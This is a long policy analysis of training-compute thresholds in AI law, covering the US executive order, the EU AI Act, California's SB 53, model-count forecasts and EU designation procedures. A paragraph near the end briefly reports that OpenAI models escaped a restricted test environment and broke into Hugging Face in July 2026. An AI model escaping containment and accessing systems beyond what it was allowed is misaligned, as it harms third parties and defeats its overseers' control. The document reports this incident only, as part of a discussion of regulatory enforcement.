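A model trained only on genetic or protein sequences uses all its compute on one subject, so it can become very good at that subject with a training run that a general-purpose developer would consider small. President Biden's executive order therefore set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, as Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) notes. This threshold was a thousand times lower than the general one. It reflects the drafters' concern about such models, but it isn't evidence of how dangerous a 10^23-operation model would be.

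A threshold of 10^23 for all models would cover many small, ordinary language models. In the EU, a model that handles only protein sequences would presumably not count as a general-purpose model, so the 10^25 threshold wouldn't apply to it however large it was. The executive order's approach was sounder because it applied the 10^23 threshold only to models trained primarily on biological data. It still required a judgment about what counted as "primarily", and a developer could try to avoid the threshold by mixing in other text.

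### What Anthropic disclosed

Most of this evidence consists of outsiders' estimates, but some comes from inside a leading developer. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and that some took considerably less, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

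McCandlish said that outsiders had overestimated how much compute Claude needed and that many recent gains had come from better algorithms. He expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much. He warned that a law relying only on a threshold of 10^26 operations could miss capable models, and cited an incident involving Hugging Face as an example.

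This is the best support so far for Hooker's argument, and counting post-training doesn't weaken it. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, reports that McCandlish confirmed on Twitter that the figure includes post-training.

Anthropic didn't say which models were below 10^26 or give a compute total for any of them, so outsiders can't compare the models' capabilities with the compute used to train them. It is also unclear whether the totals include the compute used to generate synthetic data, which the EU would count. Because Anthropic said "most", there may be exceptions among the most powerful models. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on backslashN's post, guesses that the Mythos and Fable models exceeded 10^26 while several versions of the smaller Opus did not, but he has no inside data.

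If he is right, the 10^26 threshold still covers Anthropic's strongest models but misses the tier just below them. Anthropic would remain a frontier developer under SB 53 because one model above the threshold is enough, but its models below the threshold wouldn't count as frontier models. The EU's 10^25 threshold may cover many of these, depending on what "considerably less" means.

Other large laboratories generally keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons. The outside estimate for GPT-4.5 and Sacks's figure for the leading models, both around 10^27 or higher, suggest some have used much more than Anthropic. McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, though he can't see their figures. If he is right, a threshold of 10^26 may still cover most of the other companies' leading models, at least until they learn the same methods.

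When Anthropic supported SB 53, it described the threshold of 10^26 operations as a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for models from large developers. McCandlish says the change could affect Anthropic more than most other developers. That makes the proposal more credible, although a company also benefits from announcing that it needs less compute than its rivals. Restricting the lower threshold to large developers would answer Sacks's complaint about the burden on small ones.

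### Testing the replies

Supporters of compute thresholds have several ways to respond. The table shows which objections four of them address.

| Reply | Algorithmic progress | Distillation | Post-training | Inference | Specialised models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the threshold | For a time | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Count post-training | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| Adjust for efficiency | Yes, if measurable | Partly | Partly | No | No |
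| Add rules on inference | No | Partly | No | Partly | No |

Lowering the threshold is the simplest reply and helps with the most objections, because it covers more of the efficient models regardless of how they became efficient. But a cut from 10^26 to 10^25 works for only 27 months at the 2024 rate of progress, 12 months at Epoch AI's rate and as little as seven at MIRI's highest. Each further cut also covers more harmless models.

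The main reason to count post-training compute is that leaving it out would encourage developers to shift compute to post-training. Counting it doesn't help with a model that needs little compute in total.

A regulator could instead use effective compute, which multiplies actual compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. This would account for algorithmic progress, but it would make a legal classification depend on a number that researchers disagree on. Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP two years after the base year. At Gundlach's rate of 1.6× a year, its effective compute is 7.7 × 10^25, below a threshold of 10^26. At Epoch AI's rate of 10× a year, it is 3 × 10^27, or thirty times the threshold. An industry-wide rate would also be unfair to inefficient developers and too generous to efficient ones.

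Measuring a model's pre-training loss would avoid the need to estimate the rate of algorithmic progress, since better pre-training methods show up in the loss itself. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories use loss, among other measurements, to set common limits. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded by publishing Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but stressed that it doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows pre-training. A limit based on loss would therefore account for algorithmic progress in pre-training but miss reinforcement learning, the stage that produced GPT-5's advantage.

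Rules on inference would apply to companies that run models for others. These companies might have to verify their customers' identities and watch for one customer trying the same attack thousands of times. The same monitoring could reveal someone collecting millions of answers to train a student model. *Beyond Training* examined twenty such mechanisms and found that commercial technology already exists for fifteen. None would be adequate against a government determined to evade the rules, and they are much less effective when people run a downloaded model on their own machines. Monitoring individual questions also intrudes far more on users' privacy than counting the FLOP in a training run.

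The remaining reply, from Heim and Koessler, is to use compute only as a first filter. This mainly helps with harmless models above the threshold, but all five objections concern dangerous models below it.

A compute threshold can still give regulators useful warning about some models that fall below it. Distilled models and small models with better algorithms usually reach abilities that a larger model had first, so regulators should learn what is coming by examining the leading models. This works only if the leading models are above the threshold, and Anthropic's disclosure suggests that a threshold of 10^26 no longer guarantees that. A threshold of 10^25 for large developers, with post-training compute included, would be much more likely to cover them. It would not give this warning about specialised biology models, which may have no larger predecessor to examine and would need their own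 trigger.

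## How the numbers were chosen and how they can be kept current

The 10^26 threshold began as a placeholder. When President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, he told the Commerce Department to define which models developers had to report to the government, and to update the definition regularly. Until Commerce did so, the order covered any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (Federal Register, 2023). EU negotiators agreed on 10^25 for the AI Act that December.

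### Executive Order 14110

Developers of covered models had to report their training plans, security measures, test results and who held the models' weights (their trained parameters). The order set a separate threshold for hardware. Anyone with a computing cluster that could theoretically perform 10^20 operations per second, in one data centre and on a fast network, had to report its location and capacity. This threshold is a speed, which may be why ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* also describes 10^26, a total number of operations, as a speed. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size performs 10^26 operations in about 29 days, so the government would have learned from the cluster reports who could complete a covered training run within a month.

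Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* identified one protein model, xTrimoPGLM-100B, that was trained with about six times the compute of the order's 10^23 FLOP threshold for biological models, and more than a dozen others within a factor of ten of the threshold. A Chinese university and a Chinese company trained xTrimoPGLM-100B, so the order probably didn't apply to it. The paper also showed that, because the lower threshold covered only models trained "primarily" on biological data, a text model trained with 10^25 FLOP could be trained on all of the roughly seven billion known protein sequences as well and still escape it.

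President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), but other governments had already started to copy its main threshold. Federal policy has since moved away from published thresholds. Under an executive order of June 2026, agencies use classified tests to identify "covered frontier models", and the National Security Agency makes the final decision, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026).

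### Why 10^26 and 10^25

The best-documented reason for 10^26 is that no existing model had reached it. The people who wrote the early rules told reporters that the number was an imperfect way to separate the best models of the day from the next generation. Scott Wiener, the California state senator behind SB 1047, defended it similarly in 2024, arguing that developers had already tested existing public models for highly hazardous capabilities, so a threshold above those models would avoid needless testing. Transformer made the same case for a threshold between GPT-4's compute and the amount people then expected GPT-5 to use.

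This is a sensible reason to put the threshold above the models people had already tested, but it doesn't show how far above. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so 5 × 10^25 would have fitted the argument just as well as 10^26. Nobody could have measured the dangers of a 10^26 model in 2023, because the first one came out 16 months later.

The reasons for the EU's number are harder to find, as Hooker complained. Four known models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, had passed 10^25 by the end of 2023, so the EU's threshold covered the leading models of the day, while the US threshold would cover only their successors. Yet the EU attached heavier duties to its lower threshold than the United States did to its higher one, whereas a two-tier system would attach the heavier duties to the higher threshold.

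Cost doesn't explain the choice of numbers either. Clark (2024), in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, put a 10^26 run at about $69 million, close to Heim and Koessler's estimate. He assumed 8-bit arithmetic, and 16-bit arithmetic would roughly double the cost. Neither figure matches a natural boundary between small and large companies.

### The thresholds side by side

The table lists the main compute thresholds that governments have adopted, dropped or are considering. The AI Diffusion Framework was an export rule that the Biden administration issued in its last days. The proposal to raise the EU threshold comes from Erben and colleagues, whose work Ansari summarises.

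| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Status | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 | In force | Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, protection against theft |
| EU guidelines, general-purpose models | 10^23, as an indicator | In use | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10^26, plus two other conditions | In force | Risk assessment and mitigation, incident monitoring |
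| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | In force | Transparency reports, with heavier duties for large companies |
| New York and Illinois | 10^26 | Enacted | Safety duties for frontier developers |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological data | Revoked January 2025 | Reports on training, security and test results |
| US AI Diffusion Framework | 10^26 | Dropped May 2025 | Export controls on model weights |
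| California, SB 1047 | 10^26 and a cost over $100 million | Vetoed September 2024 | Safety testing |
| US House bipartisan draft | 10^26 | Proposed | Frontier-model duties, still in draft |
| Erben and colleagues, for the EU | 10^26 | Proposed | The EU's systemic-risk duties, for fewer models |
| Anthropic, for large developers | 10^25 | Proposed June 2026 | Frontier-model duties |

The apparent consensus on 10^26 is weak evidence that the number is right. Most of the rules that use it came after the executive order, and their drafters could adopt a familiar figure without having to justify a new one.

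South Korea's version is the most unusual because it adds two conditions to the compute threshold, that a system be state of the art and that it be capable of widespread, significant effects. The operator of a system that meets all three conditions must manage its risks throughout its life and watch for safety incidents. The number is in a presidential decree, so the government can change it without amending the Act. What counts as "state of the art" also changes as the technology does, so Korea combines a fixed threshold with a rough relative one.

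### How many models the thresholds will cover

A fixed threshold covers more models every year as large training runs become more common. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that by the end of 2028 there will be between 103 and 306 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and between 45 and 148 trained with more than 10^26. Both ranges are 90% intervals.

They began with the total compute available for AI and divided it among models:

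1. Total AI compute grows about 4.1 times a year. This is a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, with three times as much weight on the lower one.
2. Training of publicly released models takes 40% of that compute in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.
3. The largest training run of the year takes between about 5% and 50% of the training compute. At 50%, at most two models of that size can exist. At 5%, there could be twenty.
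4. Models within a factor of ten of the largest share about 90% of the training compute, the next tenfold band down shares about 9%, and so on.
5. A program draws models at random from each band until it has used up the band's compute, then counts how many exceed each threshold. It repeats this 1,000 times with different growth rates and shares.

In 2023, for example, known models used about 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP in total. The largest, Gemini Ultra, used 5 × 10^25 FLOP, or 37%. Models within a factor of ten of Gemini Ultra's compute used about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, enough for twelve models averaging 10^25 FLOP.

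| Models by the end of the year (median and 90% interval) | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10^27 | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |

Kumar and Manning checked their method by "predicting" the years 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell inside the 90% interval. This test is weaker than it sounds because they had fitted the method to data from 2017 to 2023. The assumption most likely to fail is that compute will be spread across models as it was in those years.

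The forecast's count also differs from the one a regulator would make. Its medians are probably too low, because the data come from Epoch AI's list of notable models, which leaves out many smaller ones. But the forecast also includes models that a regulator might not count, since some will be available only in China and others may be classed as video generators rather than general-purpose models.

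Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used a different method and got a similar answer. It projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a range from 10 if investment stalls to 80 if it booms, compared with Kumar and Manning's 24. By 2030 its range is 61 to 528. Both forecasts rely on the same database, so they could easily share mistakes.

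### What Epoch AI has counted

Epoch AI has identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, the newest from mid-2025. It thinks another 22 fell short but cannot rule them out. Kumar and Manning's median estimate of 45 by the end of 2025 is consistent with these counts. Only two of the 33, Grok 3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Claude Opus 4 (a speculative 1.5 × 10^26), have estimates above 10^26. Eight have no numerical estimate.

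These counts are much less certain than they look. Where a developer keeps its figures secret, Epoch AI often estimates compute from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when tested on models with known compute. For the records it labels "speculative", Epoch AI accepts an error of up to a factor of 30 in either direction. Estimates for GPT-4.5 fall on both sides of California's threshold. Epoch AI's list puts the model at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the threshold, but the outside estimate that Mertens and colleagues used was about 4 × 10^27, or 40 times the threshold.

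The largest publicly known runs have also grown more slowly than the forecasts assumed. Epoch AI estimates that compute for leading language models has grown about five times a year since 2020. But in September 2026 it still listed Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes the pause partly to a chip shortage. A 10^27 run would have occupied at least 200,000 of the roughly 500,000 chips OpenAI had at the start of 2025. Reinforcement learning also offered similar gains for much less money.

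Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 operations in training. If other companies have been as efficient, the forecasts of how many models will exceed 10^26 are too high. Regulators would then have fewer models to oversee, because capable models would be staying below the threshold.

Model counts also exaggerate the workload because a regulator can review one company's security once for all its models, and the 33 models on Epoch AI's list come from only 12 developers. Even so, 165 models would be nearly five for each of the 36 people in the AI Office's evaluation unit when enforcement began.

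### Fixed thresholds and scheduled reviews

A fixed threshold gives developers the most legal certainty. A company planning a training run for 2028 can work out today whether the rule will apply, and the answer doesn't depend on what its competitors do.

The drawback is that the threshold comes to cover a very different group of models. Only two models had passed 10^23 FLOP by the end of 2017, and both played the board game Go. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) counted 81 by April 2024, and a year later Epoch AI put the number at 324 or more. A law that used 10^23 FLOP to pick out the most advanced models in 2017 would now cover hundreds of ordinary ones.

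Most drafters combine a fixed number with some way to revise it. The European Commission can amend the EU threshold, and a California agency must recommend updates every year. The Institute for Law and AI argues that any threshold will become obsolete, so lawmakers should make quick and regular updates a core part of the design.

Reviews make it harder for developers to predict future thresholds. A regulator can limit this uncertainty by announcing changes early and applying them only to training runs that start later. The bigger problem is that reviewers may disagree about whether to raise or lower the threshold. Erben and colleagues want the EU to raise its threshold to 10^26, while Anthropic wants 10^25 for large developers. If each side can block the other, the threshold will stay the same.

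### Automatic indexing

Indexing adjusts the threshold by formula, as tax laws adjust income bands for inflation. If the formula uses a constant, such as a fivefold rise every year, the threshold is almost as predictable as a fixed number. If the formula uses measured growth, developers have to wait for each year's figure and may dispute how the regulator calculated it.

It is hard to decide what to index the threshold to. Training runs are getting larger, which is a reason to raise it if the aim is to cover only the leading models. But developers also need less compute to reach the same ability, which is a reason to lower it if the aim is to keep covering that ability. Starting from 10^26, an index that follows fivefold yearly growth in training runs reaches 1.25 × 10^28 after three years. An index that follows the 2.8-fold yearly efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024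 falls to 4.6 × 10^24. Either index could be described as keeping the threshold current, though the results differ by a factor of about 2,700.

SB 1047's extra condition on cost would have raised its effective compute threshold automatically as compute got cheaper. At Clark's prices, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2024. If the compute that a dollar buys doubles every two years, the same sum would buy 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP in 2026 and 5.8 × 10^26 in 2028. The threshold would have quadrupled in four years even if no one had decided that larger models had become safe.

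### Relative thresholds

A relative threshold moves with the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning suggest, for example, that a regulator could note the largest existing model every three months and cover any new model with at least a tenth of its compute. They forecast that this would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, while the number of new models above a fixed threshold of 10^26 would rise from about 17 in 2026 to 34 in 2028.

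To see what happens to older models, suppose the compute used in the largest training run grows fivefold each year. Suppose also that developers release six models a year, using 100%, 60%, 30%, 15%, 6% and 3% of that year's largest amount, and that all of them stay in use.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest run (FLOP) | 2 × 10^26 | 10^27 | 5 × 10^27 |
| Relative threshold, a tenth of the largest | 2 × 10^25 | 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 |
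| Models in use | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Covered by a fixed threshold of 10^26 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Covered by the relative threshold | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Covered if models never lose their status | 4 | 8 | 12 |

The relative threshold keeps the regulator's workload steady, but only by dropping older models. By year 3 it no longer covers any model from year 1, including the most powerful one. If that model could help a novice grow a dangerous virus in year 1, it still can, and if its developer published the weights, anyone may have a copy.

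Korea's combination has the same weakness. If "state of the art" meant within a factor of ten of the leader, Korea's safety rules would cover at most 2 models in the first of the three years and at most 6 in each of the other two.

Kumar and Manning note that the choice between an absolute and a relative threshold depends on whether a model is risky because of its absolute compute or because of how it compares with the leading models. A relative threshold therefore suits hacking, where defenders can catch up with old models, better than it suits biological weapons.

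One remedy is to set each model's status permanently at release. Epoch AI does this in its database, where a model counts as "frontier" if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. Regulators who did the same would keep supervising the dangerous models from year 1, but their list would grow to 12 models by year 3, the same number as under the fixed threshold.

Relative thresholds are also the worst of these options for legal certainty, because a company's duties depend on training compute totals that its rivals keep secret. A threshold of one tenth of the largest run would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP if that run is Grok 4, about 10^26 if Sacks is right about the leading models, and 4 × 10^26 if the high estimate for GPT-4.5 is correct. Publishing an official figure every quarter would tell companies which number to use, but the regulator would first have to get the true totals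 from developers. A company could also free its own older models from the rules by training a much larger one.

The strongest argument against relying on a relative threshold is that it rises with spending even when the compute needed for dangerous abilities is falling. In the example, the threshold rises 25-fold in two years, while the compute needed for a given ability would fall nearly eightfold at the 2024 rate of efficiency gains. A relative threshold is still a reasonable way to decide which new models a small staff should examine first. But the decision to release a model from its duties should depend on tests of that model, since the size of someone else's training run doesn't make it safer.

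## How the EU designates models with systemic risk

Under the EU AI Act, a provider whose model used more than 10^25 FLOP in training can argue that it should be exempt from the heavier duties, and the European Commission can impose those duties on a model below that threshold. Articles 51 and 52 set out the procedure, and Annex XIII lists what the Commission must consider when it designates a model itself.

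### The legal test

Article 3(65) of the Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market (quoted in Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, 2025). That impact can come from the model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale through the companies that build on the model. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives examples such as making biological weapons easier to develop, losing control of an autonomous model, and spreading disinformation at scale.

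High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The standard therefore rises whenever a developer releases a better model. GPT-4 met it in 2023 but would not meet it now, although its capabilities have not changed.

The European Commission's *Article 51* page gives two routes for classifying a model as having systemic risk. On the capability route, a model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, which evaluators should assess with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks. The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, so the Commission does not have to test the model first. On the designation route, the Commission decides that a model has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact.

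The legal test is whether a model has high-impact capabilities, and training compute is only a proxy for them. A model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP that matched the most advanced models would also meet the test, and would count as a model with systemic risk without any decision by the Commission. Its provider might not know this, because the Act names no benchmarks or passing scores. The Commission can add them by delegated act, but does not seem to consider this urgent. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that listed systemic-risk criteria among the year's "de-prioritised" items.

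A 2023 negotiating note from the Council of the EU describes a draft of the Act with two numerical thresholds, one for training compute and one for business users. In the final Act, only compute creates a presumption of high-impact capabilities. Annex XIII still includes a figure for business users, but it has a much weaker effect.

### Notifying the Commission

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the capability test, or of learning that the model will meet it, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. Providers can be expected to give early notice because training a large model takes a lot of planning and developers allocate the compute in advance, according to Recital 112 on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's site.

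Suppose a company approves a training run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP on 1 March, to begin on 29 March. It knows on 1 March that the model will pass the threshold, so the notification is due by 15 March, two weeks before training starts.

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in a study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, estimate that developers usually become certain that a model will reach the compute threshold one to three weeks before the final pre-training run. They had little public information and relied partly on informal conversations with AI companies' staff. They recommend that developers give notice in three stages: when they allocate the compute, when training ends and when the model is final. The first notice would give the number and type of chips, their expected utilisation, the planned duration of training and the model's basic architecture. The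 AI Office could use these details to check the compute estimate, but not to learn what the model can do.

If a provider does not report a model, the Commission can designate it after finding out about it. Erben and colleagues suggest looking for models that perform unusually well for their reported compute, keeping a register of large computing clusters and protecting whistleblowers. Comparing performance with reported compute would also cast suspicion on honest, efficient developers, so the comparison can justify an investigation but not a conclusion that a provider broke the rules.

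### Contesting the presumption

When a provider notifies the Commission, it can argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics, but it must substantiate its arguments. If the Commission finds them too weak, it must reject them, and the model stays classified as posing systemic risk.

The Commission's 2025 guidelines require these arguments to be based on the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). A provider would have a good case if its model took 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP to train but scored no better than the leading models of two years earlier. Such models must exist, given how much developers differ in how efficiently they train. Evidence that the provider has strong safeguards or few customers would presumably not be enough.

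Article 52 is worded more broadly than the guidelines. It covers a model that meets the capability test but poses no systemic risk, so a provider could in theory concede that its model is among the most advanced and argue that it poses no such risk for some other reason. The guidelines leave little room for that argument, but they do not bind the EU's Court of Justice, which might interpret the article more broadly.

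Providers have to present their arguments with the notification, which can fall due before training begins. The company in the example above would have only forecasts of the model's performance by 15 March, and it would miss the deadline if it waited for test results. Article 52 also sets no date by which the Commission must answer, and it does not suspend the heavier duties while the provider waits.

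Providers can ask the Commission to reassess a model that it designated individually, but Article 52 has no such procedure for a model classified under the compute presumption. On a literal reading, a 2024 model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP keeps its classification even after dozens of newer models have overtaken it.

### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113* explains that an alert brings a model to the Commission's attention, supplementing the AI Office's own monitoring. The alert does not itself classify the model.

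The European Commission accepts that models behind the state of the art may pose systemic risk through their reach, scalability or scaffolding (the surrounding software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks). For these models, the Commission must consider the seven criteria in Annex XIII. Prighter's *Annex XIII* lists them, and the table shows how far each can be measured today.

| Annex XIII criterion | Can it be measured today? |
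|---|---|
| (a) Number of parameters | Yes, by the developer, though many keep it secret |
| (b) Quality or size of the training data | Size, yes, in tokens; there is no agreed measure of quality |
| (c) Training compute, or the cost, time or energy of training | Yes, roughly |
| (d) Types of input and output | Yes, by anyone with access to the model |
| (e) Capabilities, including autonomy and tool use | Partly; many tests exist, but no official passing scores |
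| (f) Impact on the EU market through reach, presumed at 10,000 registered business users in the EU | Partly; each company can count its own customers, but nobody adds up the totals |
| (g) Number of registered end-users | Partly, for the same reason |

Criteria (a) to (c) mostly describe the size of the training effort. A model below 10^25 FLOP will usually not stand out on any of them, so its designation is likely to depend on its capabilities or its users. The European Commission has indicated that a model's autonomy or use of tools "can be decisive". However, *Recital 111* calls for an overall assessment, so a provider can't easily predict the result from any single figure.

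In October 2025, the Joint Research Centre published six external studies to help with these judgments. They cover compute thresholds, the definition of a general-purpose model, modified models, high-impact capabilities, safety benchmarks and reach (Joint Research Centre, 2025). The studies give their authors' views and do not bind the Commission.

The capabilities study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* would combine scores from many existing benchmarks through principal components analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted mix of scores that best accounts for the differences between models. If models that do well in mathematics also tend to do well in coding and reading, one number can summarise all three, and a regulator can compare a new model's number with those of the leading models. That suits the legal definition, which is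 about the most advanced models in general. But a summary score could easily miss a model that is mediocre at most things and very good at one dangerous task.

Röttger and colleagues propose counting, for each model, the registered users who send more than a set number of requests in a month. Where a service needs no registration, they would count IP addresses, which is less accurate because one person may use several. They leave the regulator to set the number of requests.

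The hardest users to count are those who reach a model through another company's product. A developer may sell access to an app maker and record one customer, while the app has a million users. Röttger and colleagues therefore propose that app makers also report their users, with an exemption for companies that serve few people. They reject public measures such as download counts, which do not show how many people use a model or whether they are in the EU. Surveys would also fail, since most people who use a chatbot do not know which model and version they are using.

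Their method seems workable, but they do not address whether the Act allows the Commission to demand these monthly reports. Many of the companies that would have to file them only host or resell models. Without the reports, the Commission would have only a partial count for any model that several companies offer, and freely downloadable models would be the hardest to assess.

### A popular model at 8 × 10^24 FLOP

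Suppose a company trains a cheap general-purpose model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP. Its benchmark scores are well below those of the leading models, but 60 million people in the EU use its chatbot every month and 25,000 EU businesses have registered accounts.

1. The model generates text, can do a wide range of tasks and used far more than 10^23 FLOP, so it is a general-purpose model with the ordinary duties.
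2. Its compute is below 10^25, so the law does not presume high-impact capabilities.
3. The company compares it with the most advanced models and finds that it does not match them. The model fails the capability test, and the company has nothing to notify. The size of its user base does not change this.
4. The 25,000 business accounts exceed the figure of 10,000 in Annex XIII. If the Commission examines the model, it must presume a high impact on the EU market. That settles criterion (f) and leaves the classification open.
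5. The scientific panel sends an alert, or the AI Office notices the model itself. The Commission then weighs the model's reach against its modest size and abilities.
6. If the Commission designates the model, the company takes on the heavier duties. After six months it can ask for a reassessment, provided that it has new, objective and detailed reasons, such as a fall in business accounts to 6,000. If the Commission refuses, the company has to wait another six months before asking again.

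The result at step 5 is hard to predict because the Act is inconsistent about reach. Article 51 lets the Commission designate a model for an equivalent *impact*, and Recital 111 treats significant impact through reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities. Yet Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, which this model lacks. Article 51's wording probably supports the designation, but the company would have a serious argument in court.

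The benefit of designation is also doubtful. Röttger and colleagues link reach mainly to harm from biased models. A slight political slant makes little difference in one conversation but could shift public opinion across millions. They think this harm is almost certainly happening already, though it is less severe than the harm people fear from the most capable models. Protecting a model against theft does nothing about a political slant, but requirements to assess and document risks could help, because a provider can include tests for bias.

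In 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, a separate EU law that regulates online platforms (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). The designation applies to the ChatGPT service and does not give any OpenAI model systemic-risk status under the AI Act. Lena-Maria Böswald, a policy researcher whose analysis Uuk summarises, sees the Digital Services Act as the main framework for risks from ChatGPT's design and use. She still wants the AI Act to set duties for the model, because the Digital Services Act does not regulate training.

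For the invented company, the Digital Services Act would be the better tool if the problem were in the chatbot and the chatbot qualified as a platform or search engine. Designating the model would make more sense if the same bias appeared in the products of the 25,000 businesses that use it.

The company could also lose its exemption without any decision by the Commission, because later training counts toward the compute total. Once that total passed 10^25 floating-point operations, the company would have two weeks to notify the Commission.

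### Added duties and enforcement so far

The heavier duties of evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting and security are the same whichever way a model is designated. They include deliberately trying to make the model misbehave, according to Foo's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply*.

These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), it can now demand documents and information under Article 91, access and evaluate models under Article 92, order corrective measures under Article 93 and impose fines under Article 101. Stan notes that a provider can be fined just for refusing an information request. The powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered.

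The AI Office began with information requests, as expected of a supervisor still building its technical staff. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, reports that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties. The AI Office must therefore already be treating some models as having systemic risk. It can do so without a formal decision where the compute presumption applies.

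It is unclear whether the Commission has formally designated any model individually. Article 52 requires it to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. The Commission's page on Article 52 links to the guidelines but not to a list. Without a list, a business choosing a model has to ask the provider about the model's status, and researchers cannot check whether the Commission has missed any models.

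In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. According to Uuk's summary, The New York Times called the case a murky area for enforcement because the Act generally exempts testing before release. The Commission may therefore not be told about an accident during testing, even if it was notified of the model before training started.

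Staffing limits what the Commission can do with its new powers. McNeil (2026) counted 38 people at the launch in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, and Uuk's newsletter put the AI safety unit at about 40 in October. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. A shortage would affect individual designations most, because for a model below the compute threshold the AI Office has to assemble the evidence itself and defend its judgment if the provider sues. For models above the threshold, it can apply the compute presumption from the provider's notification.

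### The dispute over 10^25

Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act "when necessary" for it to reflect the state of the art. The Commission decides when an amendment is necessary, which makes the duty hard to enforce. The Article mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons, but does not indicate whether the threshold should rise or fall.

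By July 2025, France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, also supported revising the threshold, though not necessarily raising it, and adding a rebuttal mechanism. Article 52 already lets providers contest the presumption, so the experts presumably wanted a stronger or clearer procedure.

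The Commission planned to brief member states on an update that September. It preferred to keep this separate from its wider simplification of EU digital law, which became the Digital Omnibus. In February 2026, the internal note that LexisNexis describes listed a review of the compute threshold as a priority for the year. Two months later, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 in the coming months. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which includes the Omnibus amendments, still sets the threshold at 10^25. The Commission does not appear to have proposed or adopted a delegated act to change it since.

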